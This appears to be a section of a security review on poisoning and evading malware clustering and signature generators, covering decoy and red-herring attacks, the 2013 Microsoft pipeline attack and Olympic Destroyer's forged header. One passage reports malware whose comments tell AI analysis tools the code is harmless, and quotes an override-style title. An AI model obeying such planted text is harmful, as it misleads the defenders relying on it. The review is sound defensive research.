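### Decoys that keep worm samples apart

The nearest direct evidence comes from programs that write signatures for worms, which spread by themselves over a network. A polymorphic worm changes most of its bytes from copy to copy, but a few must stay fixed for it to break into its target. Polygraph, a research system from 2005, collects suspicious network connections and looks for these fixed bytes. It can produce three kinds of signature:

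- a conjunction, which requires several byte patterns in any order
- a token subsequence, which requires them in a fixed order and is the kind the web-traffic system uses
- a Bayes signature, which gives each pattern a score and raises an alarm when the total is high enough

For the first two kinds, Polygraph clusters the connections first, because some may be harmless. It starts with each connection in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would raise the fewest false alarms on ordinary traffic.

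*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) exploits this rule with decoys. Each time the worm attacks a machine, it also sends a harmless connection that shares some random strings with that copy of the worm but lacks the essential bytes. The copy and its decoy share a long, unusual set of strings, so their joint signature raises even fewer false alarms than one based on the worm's essential bytes. Polygraph therefore tends to pair each copy with its decoy instead of grouping the copies together. The signature from such a pair contains strings that no other copy has.

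The decoys mislead Bayes signatures in another way, by including many overlapping pieces of a string found in 5% to 20% of ordinary requests, such as a browser's name. An ordinary request with the whole string gets the score for every piece, so its total can exceed the worm's. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every copy of the worm also flagged 11.7% of ordinary requests, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

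Polygraph's software was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version and tested it on five copies of a simulated worm. The table shows how often the attack left Polygraph without a useful signature. Each cell has two figures for two choices of ordinary strings, the first tested in 45 runs and the second in 20.

| Signature | One decoy per copy | Two decoys per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73%, 65% | 89%, 95% |
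| Token subsequence | 60%, 40% | 73%, 90% |
| Bayes | 100%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| All three at once | 44%, 20% | 62%, 85% |

Polygraph's designers had reported that it tolerates at least 80% noise. With one decoy per copy, only 50% of the connections are noise, but the attacker has designed that noise. Perdisci and colleagues conclude that this is enough to defeat Polygraph most of the time. The table supports their conclusion for most of the individual signature types, but not for all three together. In that case, attacks with one decoy per copy succeeded in less than half of the runs.

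This is the only one of these experiments in which researchers corrupted clusters and then measured the signatures. But the clusters hold network connections, and the attack splits a group that belongs together instead of joining separate groups as a bridge does. The attack also needs far more added data, at least half of the pool compared with a few percent in the Malheur experiment. But the attacker doesn't need to know anyone else's data, because each decoy only has to resemble the copy sent with it.

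The attack would not carry over directly to single linkage with a fixed cut-off distance. Under that method, new samples cannot break existing links, so two copies close enough to share a cluster would stay together no matter how many decoys were added. Polygraph is vulnerable because once a copy has merged with its decoy, it no longer has a useful signature in common with other copies.

### Real samples with misleading features

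A defender can remove Polygraph's decoys by checking whether each connection really breaks into a machine. *Paragraph* (2006), by Newsome, Karp and Song, who had also designed Polygraph, shows that this check isn't enough, because every sample in its attacks is a real worm with the correct label.

The attacker adds features that the worm doesn't need, called red herrings. In the randomised version, each copy includes each of α red herrings with probability p. A conjunction signature requires every feature that all s collected copies share, which on average includes αpˢ red herrings. A new copy has all of them with probability p raised to that number, so the share of new copies that the signature misses is

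F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ).

With 400 red herrings and p = 0.995, about 242 of them appear in all of the first 100 copies. The signature requires all 242, so it misses the roughly 70% of new copies that lack at least one. Tests with a real exploit and Polygraph's conjunction method matched the formula.

In the other version, every copy starts with all 400 red herrings. Whenever a new signature appears, the attacker drops one red herring, and every later copy evades that signature until the next update. Defenders need 400 rounds to remove them all.

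Newsome and colleagues model the effect on an outbreak with a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 monitored addresses. An unblocked worm infects about a thousandth of the machines that are still clean between one sample reaching a monitored address and the next. Without red herrings, Polygraph needs five samples and stops the worm after about 5,000 infections, or 0.5%. If the worm drops its red herrings one at a time, infections rise to 330,000, or 33%. The randomised version of the attack reaches 305,000 at p = 0.999. Real defenders could not distribute signatures instantly, as the model assumes, so the delay could be worse.

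If a signature requires every feature its cluster shares, better clustering can't help detect more malware. Suppose all copies contain the essential pattern W, but some share the red herrings 1, 2 and 3 while others share 2, 3 and 4. A single cluster gives a signature that requires W, 2 and 3. Splitting it gives two signatures, one that also requires 1 and one that also requires 4, so they detect nothing that the single signature misses. Merging clusters can only remove requirements, so before any signature is discarded, a merger can cause false alarms but not missed malware.

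This attack spoils the signature of a correct cluster without interfering with other people's samples, as a bridging attack would. It may be easier for an attacker who only wants to protect one family, because it requires no knowledge of the surrounding data. A bridging attack could instead spoil the signatures of other people's families.

The choice of signature generator makes a large difference. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding features once a signature raises few enough false alarms. Against the same 400 red herrings, it missed only 5% of new copies after 100 samples. Newsome and colleagues found that an attacker could still delay it if they could also plant harmless connections among the suspicious ones.

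Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, extend the argument from particular systems to any algorithm that learns signatures by extracting patterns. They prove limits on how accurate such an algorithm can be when an attacker controls the samples. Their basic case is a signature that raises an alarm only if every byte pattern in a set is present. A signature for the Lion worm, for example, might require two short sequences. They show that the limits also hold for more complex signatures, such as regular expressions.

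Suppose every copy of a worm seen so far contains patterns A and B, but the worm needs only one of them. A signature that requires both will miss the next copy if the attacker drops the unnecessary pattern. A signature that requires only A has the same problem if A is the unnecessary one. A signature that accepts either pattern catches every copy, but it raises false alarms if the attacker borrowed the unnecessary pattern from legitimate requests. It is impossible to tell from the samples alone which signature is right.

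These limits apply even when all the samples come from one worm and nobody has added a bridging sample, so even a clustering algorithm that resisted every poisoning sample would not guarantee good signatures.

### YARA rules and sub-clusters

Many analysts now write signatures as YARA rules, which list text or byte patterns and a condition, such as "at least five of these six". Some signature generators share the weakness of the web-traffic system. VxSig, for instance, looks for byte sequences in program code that appear to be in every file it receives, so a mixed cluster could leave it with only generic code.

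*Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2020) introduced AutoYara, which can handle a mixed cluster better. The tool extracts byte sequences of 8 to 1,024 bytes and builds a table of which files contain which sequences. It then uses biclustering to look for groups of files that share groups of sequences. A file matches the resulting rule if it contains most or all of the sequences in any one group. For example, one published rule matches a file that contains either 20 of 27 sequences or 7 of 9 others.

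If a bridge had merged X and Y, AutoYara might therefore separate the two families again and write a rule of the form "X's sequences or Y's sequences". That rule would detect both without becoming generic, but it would still give them one name, which would matter for attribution. AutoYara reads files rather than behaviour, which could help it separate the families, because two families that a bridge joins by their system calls may have little code in common.

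The protection depends on AutoYara finding the right groups. It normally ignores any group with fewer than five files, so a family with four known files could lose its part of the rule after being merged with a large family. If clustered separately, the four files would get a rule, because AutoYara lowers its minimum when every group is small.

Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPYara*, found that AutoYara tends to use too few groups. Their version chooses better starting points for the groups by comparing the files' similarity hashes, short codes that are alike for similar files. It also estimates how many sub-clusters a family needs from earlier runs on that family, which it finds using VirusTotal's antivirus labels. They tested it on 71,000 malware files and 22,000 benign ones that an antivirus company collected in the United States, Brazil and Japan.

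The researchers compared clean clusters with mixed ones but did not test an attack. Clusters based on similarity hashes contain files that are much alike, and average four to six files. Clusters based on VirusTotal's family labels are more varied and average about 39 files. The table shows the average share of benign files that the rules wrongly matched after the researchers rebuilt the tools' filters of common byte sequences.

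| Source of clusters | AutoYara | AutoPYara, better starting points only | AutoPYara, best number of sub-clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSdeep similarity hashes | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| VirusTotal family labels | 20.4% | 54.3% | 12.5% |

Mixed clusters thus produced far more false alarms, as the example of X and Y suggests a merger would. Cluster size may explain part of the difference, and files that share a family label are not the same as two families joined by a bridge. An actual false merger could be easier to handle if it consisted of two clearly separate groups, or harder if it contained dozens of families, like the final cluster in the Malheur attack.

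Choosing better starting points made the problem worse on mixed clusters, because the rules captured broader patterns that benign files also contained. Using the right number of sub-clusters helped a lot, but Ninan and colleagues found that number by trying many and keeping the one that gave the best rules. Fewer false alarms don't always mean a better rule. The worst number of sub-clusters gave only 3.4% false alarms, perhaps because its rules matched fewer files of any kind.

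AutoPYara normally has to estimate the number of sub-clusters, and a false merger could mislead the estimate. Suppose families X and Y each needed three sub-clusters in the past. Their merged cluster needs six, but if AutoPYara looks up the history of either family alone, it gets three. Sub-clusters would probably limit the damage from a simple merger, but even 12.5% false alarms is far too many for a rule that blocks files on people's computers. In a malware-only collection, the same rule might still help an analyst search for related samples.

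### Checking signatures against benign files

Both AutoYara and AutoPYara filter out common byte sequences before they write a rule. Raff and colleagues built AutoYara's filter from 600,000 files, and it removes sequences found in more than 0.1% of them. This filtering did not prevent the false alarms on mixed clusters. Rebuilding the filter from the newer benign files reduced AutoYara's false-alarm rate from 48.7% to 20.4%, but AutoPYara's rose from 44.4% to 54.3%. Sequences too rare for the filter to list can still occur in some benign files, and a loose condition makes those files more likely to match.

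Testing the finished signature, as the web-traffic system does, is a stronger safeguard, because any rule that matches half of the benign files would fail at once. But the test cannot replace a signature it rejects. In the example of X and Y, it prevents the false alarms, but the system no longer detects either family. An attacker who wants to hide a family may prefer that outcome, since defenders would notice false alarms.

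An attacker could also corrupt the benign data. If the reference traffic contains requests from a malware family, the test discards that family's good signatures along with the generic ones. Perdisci and colleagues suggest using traffic that is a few months old, from before new malware appeared. Newsome and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can get around that kind of precaution by planting chosen patterns in ordinary traffic before releasing the worm. Perdisci and colleagues also suggest collecting traffic from many networks and discarding only the signatures that raise false alarms in most of them, so the attacker would have to plant patterns in most of those networks.

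The test could also help analysts find false mergers. If a large cluster loses all its signatures, an analyst could cluster its members again with a lower cut-off distance, or look for samples whose removal splits it. The system discarded 18% of its signatures in February 2009 without any known attack, so losing a few is normal. Losing all of them is more suspicious, although a family that only makes ordinary-looking requests would also lose all its signatures.

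## Attribution and deployed systems: what has been observed

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which someone planted samples to corrupt a working malware clustering system. S and colleagues name no incident in their survey. In the closest known cases, outsiders attacked neighbouring parts of the same automated pipelines and got files mislabelled.

### The 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus pipeline

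In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) describe an attack on their employer, Microsoft. On 6 March 2013, someone fed the company's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of antivirus detection patterns. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malware, including a Brother printer installer and an Epson service. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to fix it.

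The slides for Batchelder and Jia's 2013 talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, explain how the attack worked. Microsoft's pipeline combined its own analysis with other vendors' verdicts to assign each file a verdict and a family, then passed the result to a signature generator. The attackers submitted about 300 crafted files to VirusTotal. Many vendors flagged the files and shared them with each other. Microsoft's system took them for disguised malware and generated signatures from their clean code, and those signatures then matched legitimate programs.

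A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began on 29 April and was still arriving in October. Batchelder and Jia believed the senders were looking for weaknesses in the signatures. The files almost caused another false alarm, and two appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, which rates antivirus products.

The case shows that outsiders can get crafted files into a commercial pipeline and change its output within a day. However, the attackers exploited trust in other vendors' verdicts and a weakness in signature generation, and the slides do not describe any clustering. They could also check their results, since anyone can see which files an antivirus product flags. Vendors rarely publish their clusters, so someone crafting bridging samples would get much less feedback.

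In experiments, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added small malicious patterns to harmless files so that antivirus engines would flag them. The false labels then poisoned classifiers trained on the data. False labels cannot change the clusters, but they could give a correct cluster the wrong name.

In another case, someone used a code-rewriting tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants and uploaded them to VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a public record of AI vulnerabilities, credits McAfee's researchers with the discovery. According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the original write-up, several vendors assigned the variants to the ransomware family even though most would not run. The write-up concludes that the variants poisoned the data used to recognise that family. The effect on behavioural clustering would probably be smaller, because a file that fails to run leaves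 little in its behaviour report. Most of the variants would be grouped with other broken files rather than placed between two families.

### Malware addressed to AI analysts

Some malware now contains text written for the language models that help analysts read suspicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples from four families, which the security company Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, a script called FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers.

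Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. In tests, the best techniques of this kind steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The text also has to be readable, so defenders can search for it.

These samples are good evidence that malware authors think about automated analysis and copy each other's tricks, but they are not evidence of attacks on clustering. The comment in FRUITSHELL does nothing when the script runs, so it would not appear in a behaviour report. It might affect systems that use a language model to turn a file's text into a feature vector before clustering. S and colleagues describe one such system, MACE, but report no tests of it against misleading text.

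### Why an attack on clustering could go unreported

The wrong signatures in March 2013 were easy to notice because they disrupted customers' computers. A false merger might go unnoticed in a pipeline that discards generic signatures, because its only symptom would be a drop in malware detection, which also happens whenever malware changes.

A bridging sample would not look like an error, because it is real malware with some added behaviour, and a scanner that flags it as malicious is correct. An operator might also not notice that two of several hundred families had merged.

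Even a search for a known kind of attack can be inconclusive. Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for signs that someone had exploited the signature weakness they had just found. They found six suspicious events but could not determine what had caused them. A search for bridging samples would be harder, because the analyst would have to know which families should be in separate clusters.

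A company that found an attack might keep quiet to protect its reputation or to avoid advertising the method. Microsoft publicly reported the crafted files it found, but it needed other vendors' help because the files were spreading through the industry's shared collections. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried a bridging attack. Attackers may also have little reason to try one, since a malware author who wants to avoid detection can disguise a program directly.

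### From a family to an actor

Clustering groups related samples, but much of the evidence for attribution, which means identifying who used them, lies outside the files. This evidence includes who rented a server, which organisations the attackers chose and who stood to gain.

A false merger could still attach one actor's name to another's tools. Suppose family X has 150 samples and analysts have good evidence that actor A wrote and used them. Family Y has 50 samples and belongs to actor B. A bridge joins the two families, and the system names the merged cluster after its most common label, so all 200 samples are labelled X. When Y next turns up on a victim's network, the software reports X, and an analyst who looks up X finds it attributed to actor A.

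The link between X and A is still correct for the original 150 files, so checking the evidence for that link would not reveal the mistake. The analyst would have to check whether the new file belongs to X. Labelling by hand can spread the same error. If clusters are pure, an analyst can name one sample and give the others the same name, but in the merged cluster the name depends on which sample the analyst opens.

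The damage also depends on whether analysts assume that only one actor uses a malware family. Criminals sell malware to each other, and many intruders use the same public tools, so a careful analyst would want more evidence than a family name before attributing an attack. But S and colleagues describe a research system that assigns malware directly to actors using fuzzy clustering, in which a sample can belong partly to several clusters. In such a system, a false merger could produce a false attribution without any further step.

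### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

The best-known attempt to mislead analysts about who was behind an attack involved Olympic Destroyer, a worm that hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony, it shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website. It also disabled the ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort.

Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018) describes first-hand how one team weighed the evidence. The company compared the worm's wiper, the component that destroys files, with its collection using a similarity system. The system found a 100% match with malware from Lazarus, a group widely linked to North Korea, and no overlap with any other known file, clean or malicious.

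The match was in the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's linker adds to most programs it builds. The header lists the development tools that produced the program's parts, their versions, and how many parts each produced, so two programs with the same header may come from the same project.

Some of the team doubted the match because other evidence did not fit. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 or more characters and never stored the passwords in the malware, while Olympic Destroyer used the password "123" and stored it in the file. North Korea also had little apparent reason to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

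A technical follow-up by Kaspersky showed that the header was false. The header described a small program built with Visual Studio 6, but the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. The wiper's start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010, which would have produced a different header. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

Less than two hours after the attack began, the attackers built another version of the wiper without its 60-minute delay. This version had a genuine header, apparently because they forgot to forge it as they had before. Kaspersky suggests that they were in a hurry.

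Other companies had meanwhile reached different conclusions. Intezer used its own code-similarity system and reported links to Chinese groups, and Cisco Talos noted techniques in common with the NotPetya and BadRabbit attacks. Kaspersky found that the code for those techniques differed and that public security blogs had already discussed the commands. Two of the worm's components shared a lot of code with other malware, but only because both were based on Mimikatz, an open-source password-stealing tool.

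Kaspersky did not name a culprit for Olympic Destroyer in March 2018. In a report from that June, listed in the online malware encyclopaedia Malpedia, the company called the actor Hades. A separate name lets analysts track an actor without first deciding whether it belongs to a known group. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, cites an October 2020 statement in which the British government blamed Russia.

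The forgery shows that at least one capable attacker had studied how analysts link samples and was willing to plant false evidence. Its purpose is less clear, but Kaspersky suggests the attackers may have wanted to test researchers' reactions and learn how to make a better forgery. The wiper left the worm's own files intact, as if its makers wanted them found.

Copying a header is closer to obfuscation than to bridging. The attackers altered their own program so that it would be grouped with someone else's malware, and they had no need to change how other people's samples were grouped. A bridge would have suited them less, because merging many families makes any one name for the cluster less convincing. The header has no effect when the program runs, so a behavioural tool such as Malheur would have ignored it.

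A forged sample can become a bridge by accident. Suppose a system links two files if they share either a Rich header or most of their code. The forged wiper shares its header with a Lazarus file and its code with the later wiper. Single linkage would then put all three in one cluster, even though the later wiper and the Lazarus file have no direct link.

### Bridges that arise without an attacker

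Many files in malware collections unintentionally join unrelated families. In *Family Ties* (2025), Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues measured how often this happens with features that can be read from a file without running it. They combined three public datasets, with 79,993 samples from 1,177 families, and clustered the samples by each of 11 features separately. They looked for mixed clusters, which contain samples from more than one family.

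For each mixed cluster, they checked whether every sample came from the same kind of off-the-shelf tool. These tools include packers, which compress or encrypt a program, as well as installers, self-extracting archives and tools that wrap a script in an executable file. The last column of the table totals the cases where every sample came from the same kind of tool.

| Feature | Precision | Clusters of two or more | Mixed clusters | Mixed clusters with a shared tool |
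|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDeep, similarity of the whole file | 0.967 | 6,501 | 443 | 177 (40%) |
| VirusTotal's structural hash | 0.939 | 7,889 | 1,191 | 712 (60%) |
| Rich header | 0.887 | 3,677 | 656 | 153 (23%) |
| List of imported functions | 0.873 | 5,638 | 790 | 335 (42%) |

The SSDeep row is the most relevant, because Vitale and colleagues clustered SSDeep values with single linkage. The precision of 0.967 looks high partly because 34,866 samples were in single-sample clusters, which are pure by definition. Among the samples that SSDeep grouped with others, precision was about 0.94.

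The errors were concentrated in the largest clusters. Nine of the ten largest SSDeep clusters mixed families, and shared tools probably explain six of them. The largest held 310 samples from five families, all built with the same installer. Another held 173 samples from 19 families, all written in the scripting language AutoIt. The three most common family names in that cluster were autinject, autoitinject and aitinject, which suggests that antivirus vendors had partly named the families after AutoIt.

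Mistakes in the family labels caused two of the other mixed clusters. The ninth probably came from a virus that attaches itself to the front of other programs. Such a virus keeps the infected program at the end of the file, and the cluster's 157 files were identical once the researchers removed the data stored there.

The files in a mixed cluster can share a tool that did not cause the mixing. Installers also appeared to explain about a tenth of the mixed clusters based on signing certificates, even though an installer does not affect a certificate. Installers are a more plausible cause of mixing in clusters based on whole-file similarity, because every file made with the same installer contains the installer's code.

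The study did not cover behaviour, but clustering files by what they do when run can still group unrelated files. Malheur, for example, produced a cluster of self-extracting archives. Vitale and colleagues note that behavioural features can also group unrelated downloaders, programs whose main job is to fetch other malware.

Some files could accidentally form the kind of bridge that Biggio and colleagues built on purpose. Suppose two malware families each make 20 kinds of system call and have 12 in common. By Malheur's formula, they are 0.89 apart. If a criminal's installer drops and runs both, its behaviour report contains all 28 kinds of call. Ignoring any calls the installer adds, the report is 0.56 from each family, close enough to join them at the cut-off distance of 0.63 used for the newer Malheur data. A virus that infects another piece of malware could have the same effect, because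 the infected file may show the behaviour of both.

Reused code creates the same kind of link. For instance, a tool that compares text could group nine scripts by unrelated authors because of the FRUITSHELL comment.

Defenders can exclude files made with the most troublesome packers and installers. Vitale and colleagues tried this along with other filters, such as ignoring very short lists of imported functions, and precision for the imported-functions feature rose by 10.3%. But about a third of their samples came from these tools, so excluding them leaves a lot of malware ungrouped. It also wouldn't stop a planted bridge, because an attacker can make one without a packer or installer.

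Accidental bridges make planted ones harder to recognise. The checks described earlier flag samples whose arrival or removal changes the clusters, so they would flag both kinds. An analyst who has already seen many flagged installers and infected files may assume that the next flagged sample is also accidental.

Samples left outside every cluster, called outliers, get even less attention. S and colleagues call the handling of outliers one of the least studied parts of malware clustering. They cite a 2025 study by Swargam, Bhandary and Nicholas, *Analyzing the Impact of Outliers in Malware Clustering*, as evidence that outliers may be mislabelled files, files with an unusual structure or possible new variants. An unfinished chain of poisoning samples would also be among the outliers.

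### High scores on easy data

A high published score is weak evidence of how well a clustering system handles such files. *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2010) re-examined a behavioural system by Bayer and colleagues that also uses single linkage. The system had reached an F-measure of 0.956 on 2,658 samples, which Bayer and colleagues had selected from 14,212 by keeping only those on which most of six antivirus products agreed.

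Li and colleagues suspected that this choice had left only the easy samples. To test this, they clustered the same data with three plagiarism detectors, which compare programs by the calls they make and take no account of malware's disguises. The detectors did about as well as the specialised method. The researchers then built a new set of 1,114 samples on which four antivirus products agreed, and all the methods did much worse on it. The last column below gives the score for putting every sample in one cluster, calculated from the size of the largest family.

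| Dataset | Largest family | Bayer and colleagues' method | Plagiarism detectors | One cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2,658 samples | 48.5% | 0.956 | 0.943 to 0.960 | 0.65 |
| New, 1,114 samples | 14% | 0.630 | 0.609 to 0.613 | 0.25 |

Putting everything in one cluster would thus score higher on the original data than the real method scored on the new data. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gap to two large families, which made up 75.5% of the original samples. When they cut each of these families to 200 samples and clustered again, the F-measure fell from 0.956 to 0.815.

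They consider their suspicion about easy samples unresolved, because the new samples had also passed a vote among antivirus products and were still hard to cluster. For the new dataset, the plagiarism detectors also used reports from a different sandbox, and report lengths varied much more within a family.

When family sizes are uneven, the F-measure can also understate the damage from an attack. The original data had 84 families. If a bridging attack left the two large ones whole and merged the other 82 into a single cluster, the F-measure would still be about 0.90. An operator who watched only that score would see a small decline, even though the system could no longer tell the small families apart, including any new ones.

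An operator also cannot assume that a falling score means an attack. Mocko and colleagues attribute the gap in quality between their two public datasets mainly to the samples, because both datasets had the same features and were collected only about two years apart.

Keeping only samples whose labels antivirus products agree on may also remove the evidence of manipulation. Li and colleagues saw no sign that malware authors were exploiting the differences between clustering methods. They suggested that either malware authors were not doing so or the selection of samples had eliminated the malware that did. A bridging sample combines the behaviour of two families, so antivirus products might well disagree about its name, and researchers who discard files with disputed labels would then never see it.
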